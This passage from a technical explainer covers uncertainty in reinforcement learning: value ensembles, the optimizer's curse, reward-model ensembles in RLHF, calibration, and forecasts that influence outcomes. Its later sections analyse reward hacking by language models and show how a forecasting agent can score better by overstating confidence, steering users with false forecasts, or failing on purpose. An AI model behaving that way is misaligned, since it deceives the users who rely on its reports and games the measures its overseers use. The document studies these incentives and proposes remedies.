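They also applied the equation to DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games and normally explores by making random moves. Exploring with the new uncertainty estimates improved its results in 51 of 57 games. In the version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time, the median score rose from 79% to 126% of a human expert's. But states can recur in Atari games, the policy changes throughout training, and the program computed local uncertainty from the network's last layer alone. O'Donoghue and colleagues call this version a heuristic. The scores show that the estimates were useful, but don't establish whether they were valid.

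The equation gives only an upper bound because it weights variances incorrectly when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a standby ticket puts the traveller on a direct flight half the time and on a route through an unfamiliar airport the other half. The agent knows these odds and the value of the direct flight, but its estimate for the other route has a standard deviation of 10 dollars. An error of 10 dollars in that estimate changes the ticket's average value by only 5, so the correct variance for the ticket is 25. The equation instead multiplies the route's variance of 100 by its probability of one half, which gives 50.

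Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a local term that makes the result exact. Leaving out discounting, it is

$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{p}\big[V_p(s')\big]\Big],$$

where $V_p(s')$ is the value of the next state if $p$ describes the environment, and $\bar V$ and $\bar p$ are posterior averages. The first part is the spread of the next state's value under the averaged model, and the second is the spread that chance would cause even if the agent knew the environment. For the standby ticket, the local term is −25. Adding the 50 carried back gives the correct 25. In a small example of their own, the tightest earlier bound was 21.3 and the true variance 15.7, so the bound was about 36% too high.

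The formula is exact only if learning about the transitions from one state reveals nothing about those from another. Neural networks are useful because they generalise between states, but this generalisation violates the condition. The formula can then give a negative variance, so Luis and colleagues impose a minimum value on the local term.

### Exploring a long chain

An agent can also estimate its uncertainty about long-run value by training an ensemble of value networks, each on its own random sample of the agent's experience. Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, picks one network at random at the start of each attempt and chooses actions with it until the attempt ends.

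Committing to one network matters when a reward lies many steps away. Suppose an agent must choose left or right at each of $N$ steps and receives a reward only if it goes right every time. Random moves succeed with probability $2^{-N}$, or about one in a million for $N = 20$. Now suppose one network in ten happens to overrate the far end of the chain. The Bellman equation carries that high value back to the earlier steps, so this network rates going right higher than going left at every step. An agent that follows one network per attempt will reach the end about once in ten attempts, however long the chain is.

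If the agent instead picks a new network at each step, and the other nine assign equal value to both actions, it moves right with probability 0.55 each time. It moves right at all twenty steps in about one of every 156,000 attempts. Researchers call the ability to pursue information over many steps deep exploration.

The standard test, DeepSea, gives a small penalty for each move to the right, so all the agent's experience favours going left until it finds the reward. Luis and colleagues ran several methods on it for 1,000 attempts with grids of different sizes. The method using the exact equation lost the least reward at every size. Thompson sampling kept one draw for the whole attempt, which makes deep exploration possible, but it learned more slowly than every method that added a bonus for uncertain values.

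### Why value ensembles are harder to trust

In supervised learning, every network in an ensemble learns from labels that someone observed. A value network mostly learns from its own predictions. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, it adjusts its estimate for $s$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Only $r$ is an observation. (This is also called bootstrapping, although it has nothing to do with the resampling of data that gave bootstrapped DQN its name.)

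Suppose state A always leads to state B without any reward, and the agent has never seen what comes after B. Five networks value B at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. If each network learns from its own estimate, their values for A will have the same spread. If all five learn from the average, they will all value A at 100, even though no data supports that value.

Using separate targets still leaves three problems. Luis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Fellows and colleagues that methods of this type infer a posterior over the Bellman update rather than over the values themselves. The values being learned also change whenever the policy changes, while much of the stored experience comes from older policies. Finally, if all the networks underestimate the value of an action, their estimates stay too low, as with the airline the agent never tried.

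The spread of a value ensemble can be too large or too small. Luis and colleagues found that it was too large in a task with seven connected rooms, and the agent spent longer exploring. On a pendulum task with rare rewards, larger ensembles didn't always do better. The team suspects that without a strong reward signal, most networks predict values near zero, and their agreement makes the agent settle on a policy too early. A designer can check the spread by running the current policy and comparing the rewards with the predictions, but this gives little information about policies the agent hasn't tried.

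### What the winning estimate is worth

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that option's value, even when its estimates are good. The opening section illustrated this optimizer's curse with two flights of equal value. The curse also occurs when the options differ in value, and in that case, using the correct posterior removes the bias.

Suppose ten actions have true values $\theta_i$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The agent's estimates are $x_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is also independent and standard normal, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54. The estimates have variance 2, so the highest estimate averages $1.54 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.18$, while the true value of the chosen action averages only 1.09.

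The posterior mean for each action is

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1+1}\, x_i = \frac{x_i}{2},$$

because the prior and the measurement are equally precise. The winner's posterior mean therefore averages 1.09, which matches its true value. This is no accident of the numbers. Once the agent has the data $x$, its choice $i^*$ is settled, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{i^*}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[\theta_{i^*} \mid x]\big] = \mathbb{E}[m_{i^*}].$$

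The agent can select as greedily as it likes without biasing a correct posterior mean. This is the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed.

Halving every estimate doesn't change which action wins here, but shrinking the estimates can change the winner when some measurements are noisier than others. If one action scores 2 with noise of variance 1 and another scores 3 with noise of variance 9, their posterior means are 1 and 0.3, so the agent should take the first.

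The proof assumes that the choice depends only on the data, that the noise model is correct, and that the prior matches the distribution of true values. An agent that assumed a prior variance of 4 instead of 1 would multiply the winning estimate by 0.8 and expect a value of 1.74, which is still 0.65 too high. The guarantee also holds only on average over cases drawn from the prior. If all ten actions were worth exactly zero, the winner's posterior mean would average 0.77.

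In practice the agent has to learn the prior from the options' estimates. In the example, these estimates have a variance of about 2, and subtracting the known noise variance of 1 leaves about 1 for the true values. With only ten options, this estimate of the prior is rough. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which does this kind of calculation while allowing for uncertainty about the prior.

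Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* that a simulation error had led them to understate the expected disappointment. For three options whose true values are one noise standard deviation apart, the decision-maker should expect a disappointment of 0.54, not 0.22. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, so the estimate can be well above the true value even when the choice is usually correct.

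*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three targets and shows that each calls for a different correction. In the ten-action example, the winning estimate exceeds the winner's own value by 1.09. It exceeds the value of the best available action, which averages 1.54, by 0.64. The regret, meaning the loss from not choosing the best action, is 0.45. The gap of 1.09 matters when an agent has to give its user a realistic prediction of the result, while regret matters when it only has to choose well.

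Another way to avoid the bias is to measure the winner again with fresh, independent data. The second measurement averages 1.09 because the noise that helped the winner doesn't recur. But a fresh sample doesn't correct a wrong model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with randomly collected data, a model with low average error, and separate samples for choosing and evaluating. The model still predicts a large benefit from the treatment it recommends, but the real benefit is zero. Its errors are concentrated in a small range of treatments, so they hardly affect the average, but the optimizer picks a treatment from that range.

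### Pessimism when the data are fixed

The bias from picking the highest estimate accumulates when an agent learns long-run values, because each learning target may use the highest estimate at the next step. Suppose an agent has ten equally good actions at every step, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 dollar. The highest estimate at the last step is then 1.54 dollars too high on average. The estimates one step earlier include that excess, and picking the highest of them adds another 1.54 dollars on average. Over 20 steps without discounting, the total reaches about 31 dollars.

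An agent that keeps acting will try the actions it overrates and learn that they are worse than it estimated. An offline reinforcement learning agent can't do this because it has only a fixed set of recorded experience. Researchers therefore make it pessimistic by subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the ensemble's mean estimate, whereas an exploring agent adds the same quantity. Subtraction changes the choice only if some actions are more uncertain than others. In the ten-action example, every action has the same posterior spread, so pessimism would lower all ten values equally and leave the choice unchanged. Pessimism helps offline because actions missing from the data should have a larger spread.

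Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a flaw in the common practice of computing one pessimistic target and training every network in the ensemble on it. Sharing a target hides disagreement, as in the example with states A and B, and can even raise the final estimate. Suppose that lowering the target at B by 10 raises the networks' predictions at A by 5. If A's own penalty is 1, its value ends up 4 higher than it would have been without pessimism. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of small random problems, and in 221 of them a penalty turned into a bonus somewhere. This can't happen when each network learns from its own targets and the agent subtracts the standard deviation only at the end, because a standard deviation is never negative.

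They tested the independent version on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot wandering through mazes. The agent had to piece together a route between opposite corners and received a reward only near the goal. CQL and IQL, two earlier methods that discourage actions missing from the data, serve as the comparison. Higher scores are better:

| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | 4 independent networks | 64 independent networks |
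|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Ensembles with shared targets failed completely in these mazes, although the code differed by only two lines. On simpler walking tasks, four networks that shared a penalised target did worse than a single network. More efficient ensembles, which share most of their weights, also failed in the mazes under most settings.

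The researchers tried eight settings for each ensemble size and reported the best, so the winning average is probably a little too high. In the large mazes, the ensemble of 64 networks beat IQL by 24 to 33 points, and its scores varied between runs by around 7 to 12 points, so this selection is unlikely to explain the whole lead. But someone with only recorded data couldn't have tested eight settings in the maze. The ensemble also needed an extra penalty on unfamiliar actions when the recordings contained only expert behaviour, since networks that were never trained on a bad action can't learn how bad it is.

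### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human preferences. They collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model that gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to the other. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from its original behaviour. The best possible policy under this objective is

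$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, that answer becomes $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as it should be, relative to an answer with a correct score. The factor is 2.7 for $\lambda = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\lambda = 0.1$. A simpler method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. This is the simplest example of the optimizer's curse. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

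Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained the reward models on the preferences of a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, which stood in for human judges. They compared three ways of combining scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models score an answer at 1 and the fifth wrongly scores it at 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0. Another answer that all five models score at 1.5 would lose under the mean but win under the two more cautious rules.

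In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, combining several reward models improved final quality by about 30% over using one, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization in this setting, but averaging the reward models did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a penalty of 0.01 on moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, and quality suffered.

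Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained the same network five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their highest-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

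On a summarization task, summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ beat the original model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that didn't. Variety from pretraining therefore helped more than variety from fine-tuning. A larger reward model trained on the same human preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some errors with the models under test. A separate language model not trained on those preferences detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

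Some errors remained in every version. In the human preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of all answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the training was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models gave these habits high scores, so their disagreement did not reveal the errors.

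The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues measured quality with the same large model that had produced the training labels, so their ensemble mainly had to cancel errors from limited data and label noise. Ensembles do this well when the errors are independent. Reward models trained on human preferences can also learn the same superficial cue and apply it to answers very different from those people rated, and an ensemble can't cancel an error that all its members share.

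These models were small by today's standards, but later work has mostly confirmed the limit and looked for ensembles that need less compute or are better designed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output heads and found that it performed about as well as three separate models, whereas shared weights failed in the mazes. One likely reason is that reward models learn from fixed human labels, while value networks learn from their own or each other's predictions, so their errors spread further.

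*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models and could have done better with models already tuned to judge answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one model instead of an ensemble to save compute. The model predicts a range of rewards, and the width of that range is used as the uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a full distribution and derives the pessimistic correction from it, which connects reward models to the offline methods above.

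Adding more reward models eventually stops helping because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that training against the average of $n$ independently drawn reward models approaches the result of training against their long-run average, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If that long-run average is correct, the language model ends up as good as if it had trained on true preferences. But the average will score lists too highly if every reward model does.

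Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of $J$ models, each with error variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

$$\rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to $0.6\,\sigma^2$, and adding more models cannot reduce it below $0.5\,\sigma^2$. The disagreement between models is proportional to $1-\rho$, so it falls as shared errors make up more of the total error.

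They also bound how much the winner's score exceeds its quality on average when it is chosen from $K$ answers. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the bound is $\sqrt{2v \log K}$, leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt. Going from 10 answers to 10,000 only doubles the bound. For the ten actions in the earlier example, the bound is 2.15, about twice the actual excess of 1.09.

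The scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share. If every model adds one point for a list, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. If the outside measure is noisy, its errors make all the reward models look wrong in the same way. They therefore propose using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact check of the answer and a judge kept out of training. The reward models' errors are calculated against each measure, and the covariance between the two sets of errors reflects the models' own mistakes.

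## Calibration, and forecasts that change what they forecast

Stated probabilities are easier to check than reward models because they can be compared with actual outcomes. Suppose a booking agent states its chance of success before each of 100 bookings. It says 90% for 50 of them, and 40 of those succeed. It says 60% for the other 50, and 20 succeed.

Written as a formula, calibration means that, for every probability $v$ that the forecaster uses,

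$$P(y = 1 \mid p = v) = v,$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's success rates are 80% where it said 90% and 40% where it said 60%, so it is overconfident at both values. The event can be a single step or a whole booking, although calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated whole, as Lin and colleagues show.

To get the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the $n$ forecasts into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size $n_b$:

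$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|.$$

Here $\bar p_b$ is the average forecast in group $b$ and $\bar y_b$ is the share of that group's events that happened. The agent's ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how forecasts are grouped. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) uses an example in which events forecast at 40% happen 20% of the time and events forecast at 60% happen 80% of the time. If equal numbers of both fall into one wide group, the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50%, and the ECE is zero. Narrow groups can show error where there is none, because they contain few cases. If an agent's 70% forecasts are exactly right, the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in a group of ten cases will still average 0.11 by chance.

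### Calibrated and useless

The Brier score is the average of $(p - y)^2$, so lower is better. When each group contains a single forecast value $p_b$, it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(p_b - \bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

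Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate $\bar y$, and higher is better. The last part depends only on how often the event happens.

The agent succeeds on 60 of the 100 bookings. The table compares its forecasts with a corrected version of them and with a constant forecast of 60%. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half.

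| Forecasts | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

An agent that always states the base rate has a perfect ECE, but it has zero resolution and a worse Brier score than the overconfident agent. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent's confidence is useful.

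The corrected row shows the effect of recalibration. Platt scaling (1999) converts a score $s$ to the probability $1/(1 + e^{-(as+b)})$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to held-out outcomes. If $s$ is the logarithm of the stated odds, the best fit here is $a = 1$ and $b = -0.81$, which multiplies all odds by 4/9. Odds of 9 to 1 (90%) become 4 to 1 (80%), and odds of 3 to 2 (60%) become 2 to 3 (40%).

Temperature scaling uses only the multiplier. Applied to these odds, it could move a 60% forecast closer to 50% but never below it, so it can't correct this agent's forecasts. As long as $a$ is positive, neither method changes which bookings the agent rates higher, so the AUROC stays at 0.71.

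An agent's correction can also become outdated when the agent acts on it, because the held-out bookings come from the agent's old behaviour. If the agent starts asking the user a question whenever its corrected confidence is 40%, bookings at that confidence will succeed more often than the correction predicts.

### Calibration without knowledge

Recalibration assumes that future cases resemble past ones. In 1982 Dawid showed that a Bayesian must expect to be calibrated in the long run, but that expectation rests on the Bayesian's own model, which may be wrong. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, without a model or any knowledge of the events.

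*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) describes sequential calibration as a game. In each of $T$ rounds, a forecaster states the probability of an event, and an opponent who can see all previous rounds but not the current forecast decides whether the event happens. If the forecaster states $v$ in $n(v)$ rounds and the event happens in $m(v)$ of them, the total error is $\sum_v |m(v) - v\,n(v)|$.

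A forecaster that follows a fixed rule loses this game. *U-Calibration* (2023) points out that the opponent can work out the next forecast, then prevent the event if the forecast is 50% or more and cause it otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

Randomizing between two neighbouring forecasts defeats this opponent. The forecaster restricts itself to a grid of values, such as the multiples of 10% from 0% to 100%. For each value it keeps a running excess, which is the number of events that happened on the occasions it used that value minus the number forecast. If some value has an excess of exactly zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbours where the lower has been too low and the upper too high, because nothing can happen less often than 0% or more often than 100% of the time.

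Suppose that events given 60% have happened two times too often, and events given 70% one time too seldom. The forecaster says 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3, which balances the two excesses. Consider the expected change in half the sum of squared excesses, leaving out a small term that doesn't depend on the sign of the errors. If the event happens, it is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 2 \cdot (1 - 0.6) + \tfrac23 \cdot (-1) \cdot (1 - 0.7) = 0.067,$$

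and if it doesn't happen, it is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 2 \cdot (0 - 0.6) + \tfrac23 \cdot (-1) \cdot (0 - 0.7) = 0.067.$$

The opponent's choice makes no difference. The remaining 0.067 comes from the spacing of the grid, and a finer grid shrinks it. But a finer grid also leaves fewer cases per value, so chance errors matter more. With about $T^{1/3}$ grid values, the spacing and chance errors balance, and the total error grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, which was Foster and Vohra's bound. Over a million forecasts, that is an average error of about one percentage point, ignoring constants.

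For more than two decades, the best known bound on total calibration error grew as the number of forecasts raised to the power 2/3. Dai and Fishelson lowered the exponent to 0.66294, the first explicit value below 2/3. If the constants were the same, this would reduce the bound for a million forecasts by about 5%. The exponent cannot be lowered as far as 1/2.

Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. If an event happens every second round, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, though anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every outcome. Stricter tests also check calibration on selected rounds, such as every second one, and the constant forecast fails that test. But nobody can pass every such test. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) constructs sequences with a subsequence on which a broad class of computable forecasters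 are all miscalibrated. Evidence of knowledge has to come from resolution, or from beating a simple baseline on a measure such as the Brier score.

### Calibrated for a decision

A particular user may not need full calibration. Suppose a user lets the agent book when it reports more than 80% and otherwise checks the details first. The agent reports 85% for half of the bookings it makes, and 95% of those succeed. It reports 95% for the other half, and 85% of those succeed. Both numbers are wrong, but this user loses nothing, because booking was the better choice in both groups. The average report of 90% also matches the overall success rate. A user with a threshold of 90% would be worse off, because they would check the safer bookings and let the agent make the riskier ones unchecked.

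Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turned this into a definition. Let $\ell(y, a)$ be the user's loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $\delta$ be a rule that turns a forecast into an action. The forecasts are decision-calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat y, \delta(p))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, \delta(p))\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast and $y$ is the real one. This must hold for every loss in a chosen set and for every rule that is optimal under one of those losses. Users whose losses are in the set then get two guarantees. Acting as if the forecast were true does at least as well on average as any other rule in the set, and the loss they expect beforehand is right on average. Both guarantees concern the whole population of cases and don't extend to any single one.

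The usual calibration of a classifier's top answer is a special case that serves users who can only accept a label or say "I don't know" at a fixed penalty. Calibrating the full list of class probabilities would serve every user, but the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues proved that polynomially many examples are enough if users choose among a limited number of actions. Their recalibration method improved decisions on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet.

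*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to sequences chosen by an opponent. The forecasts must be right on average over the rounds in which a user takes each action. For a user who either books or checks, that means two conditions, while full calibration has one for every forecast value. In the long run, such a user couldn't have done better by replacing every "book" with "check", or the reverse. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) achieves this for all users at once when forecasting a single number, with a total loss of order $\sqrt{T}$, a rate that fully calibrated forecasts can't reach.

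These methods learn from the complete outcome of each round, but a booking agent often observes only part of it. When it checks the details first, it never finds out whether the booking would have gone through without the check.

### When no correct forecast exists

The opponent in the sequence game can react only to past forecasts, whereas a user who reads the agent's confidence before acting can also react to the current one.

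Suppose a safety officer takes precautions exactly when the forecast risk of an accident is above 50%, and an accident happens exactly when the officer takes none. Any forecast up to 50% is then followed by an accident, and any higher forecast leads to precautions that prevent it, so no forecast is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same structure for Covid-19 forecasts that trigger social distancing.

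The sudden jump at 50% causes the problem. If the probability of the event changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is correct, called a fixed point. For example, if higher forecasts lead people to take more precautions, so that a forecast of $p$ makes the risk $1 - p$, then a forecast of 50% is correct.

In theory, randomizing helps even when there is a jump. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* runs an online calibration algorithm for $n$ rounds, stores the prediction rule from each round, and then picks one at random for every new case. The calibration error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ however the outcomes react. In the accident example, the forecaster could say 50% about half the time and 51% otherwise. Accidents would then happen about half the time, as forecast. No test that varies smoothly with the forecast would find a large error, even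 though an accident would follow every forecast of 50% and none would follow 51%.

### When honesty scores worse

Even if a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may score better with another one. Suppose users cooperate more when the booking agent sounds confident, so that a booking succeeds with probability

$$f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p$$

after the agent reports $p$. The only honest report is the fixed point $p = 2/3$, where $f(p)$ is also 2/3. Boeken and colleagues split the expected Brier score of a report into an error and a chance part:

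$$\big(f(p) - p\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1 - f(p)\big).$$

The honest report has no error, but its chance part is 0.222. If the agent reports 100%, bookings succeed 80% of the time, so the error is 0.04 and the chance part is 0.16, for a total of 0.20. Reporting 100% is the best possible report under this score because it makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the chance part by more than the 20-point overstatement adds to the error.

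Proper scoring rules make the honest forecast the best one to report, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In the booking example it does, and changing the rule doesn't help much. Under the logarithmic score, whose penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, the best report is about 82%, and the booking then succeeds 73% of the time. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proves that, for this kind of influence, no strictly proper rule makes the honest report optimal unless that report is 0%, 50% or 100%.

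Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out how large the misreport can be. For the Brier score with two outcomes, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

The misreport equals the strength of the influence times the distance of the report from 50%. If a change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most $L$ times as much, the misreport is at most $L/2$. For $L$ below 1, the report lies within $L/(2(1-L))$ of the honest fixed point. With $L = 0.4$ these limits are 0.2 and 1/3, and the booking agent reaches both. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly drawn influence, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, so the problem isn't confined to hand-picked examples.

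With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can keep the error below any chosen limit if $L$ is known, but it penalizes the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. For $L = 0.4$ and a permitted distance of 0.01 between the reported and true distributions, the rule in the proof penalizes a small mistake about 110 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. Halving the permitted distance raises the factor to about 12,000. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every rule with such a guarantee, this unevenness grows exponentially as the limit is tightened. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, and when $L$ is small the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to $L$.

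Honesty may not be enough either. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. If the newspaper published 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would then match the forecast. The Brier score gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected score, though the 90% forecast nearly always ruins the bank.

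### Rewarding an honest forecast

One answer is to train the forecaster only on what has already happened. Suppose developers publish a forecast, record how often the event occurs, publish that frequency as the next forecast, and repeat. For the booking agent, starting from a forecast of zero, the next forecasts are 0.40, 0.56, 0.62 and so on towards 2/3. This works because each round takes the outcomes as given. Reinforcement learning on the Brier score would not do so, because it strengthens any report that leads to a better score, even if it does so by swaying the user. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on past data could still learn to choose forecasts for their effects, for instance if it searches over possible answers for the one with the best expected score.

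Forecasts can also be conditional on the action people take in response. The safety forecaster can give a forecast of "0% with precautions, 100% without", which is correct whatever the officer does. Boeken and colleagues showed that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. This condition is also necessary if we know only which variables affect which. A booking agent could forecast its success separately for a user who confirms the date and one who doesn't. But if a confident forecast also makes the user read the itinerary less carefully, conditioning on whether they confirm the date doesn't account for that effect.

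A correct conditional forecast may not earn the agent the best score. Suppose a user whose flight was cancelled can phone the airline, which works 50% of the time, or rebook online, which works 25% of the time. If the agent reports these probabilities, the user phones, and the agent's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead says that phoning works only 20% of the time, the user rebooks online, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the user doesn't phone. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if users may respond to forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees an honest forecast even for the action taken.

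Their first remedy is to reward the forecaster mainly for the user's result and add a small accuracy bonus based on a proper score. If the reward is 1 for a success plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), honest forecasting averages 0.65 in this example and the lie averages 0.41. The remedy requires a known measure of what the user wants and a user who always follows the forecast. The bonus must also be smaller than the gap in value between any two actions.

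A version of this suits an agent that forecasts its own success, where the temptation is cruder. Under the Brier score alone, an agent with a 70% chance of success expects a score of 0.21. It could get a perfect zero by forecasting failure and then failing on purpose. Suppose instead its reward is $y - (p - y)^2$. An honest agent that succeeds with probability $q$ then earns

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

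on average, so it gains by succeeding more often and has no reason to fail. This calculation assumes that the forecast itself doesn't influence the user. If success again has probability $0.4 + 0.4p$, the honest report earns 0.44 and a report of 100% earns 0.60, so the incentive to overclaim is stronger than under the Brier score alone.

Boeken and colleagues' other remedy removes the chance part from the score, which leaves no benefit in making outcomes predictable. If the same forecast $p$ leads to $n$ independent outcomes, of which a share $\hat q$ are successes, then

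$$(\hat q - p)^2 - \frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n-1}$$

estimates the squared error without bias. Its expected value is zero for the honest 2/3 and 0.04 for 100%. Two outcomes are enough, though the estimate is then very noisy. A simulated airline can run the same request twice, with the same forecast and the same kind of customer, but a real traveller books once. Pooling different requests to get enough outcomes brings back the earlier problem, because an agent that gives the base rate for all of them would also score zero.

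Hudson makes forecasters compete. Each one gives conditional forecasts and receives its own score minus the average score of the others. An easier-to-predict action helps all of them equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the user towards it. The user believes the most favourable forecast for each option. If phoning actually works 50% of the time, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 50%, the user phones. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25 (lower is better), so the first loses by 0.09. If both say 20%, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth.

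The proof assumes every forecaster knows the true probabilities. It guarantees an honest forecast for the action the user takes, but forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about the other actions. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson found that competitive training kept forecasts accurate across all actions, while ordinary training made them less accurate overall and left the user worse off. Using two copies of one language model as the competing forecasters would be convenient, but competition can't correct errors that both copies share.

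Developers can also hide the forecast from anyone who could react to it, an approach that goes back to Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 work on AI systems that only answer questions. For example, a booking agent could state its confidence every time, while the developers hide it from the user in a random tenth of bookings and score only those. If the agent can't tell which bookings these are, it has no reason to exaggerate. However, it learns to report its chance of success with a user who has seen no forecast. If such users behave like those who see a forecast of 50%, the agent reports 60%, and showing that number to a user raises the true chance to 64%.

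## Conformal prediction when actions shift the data

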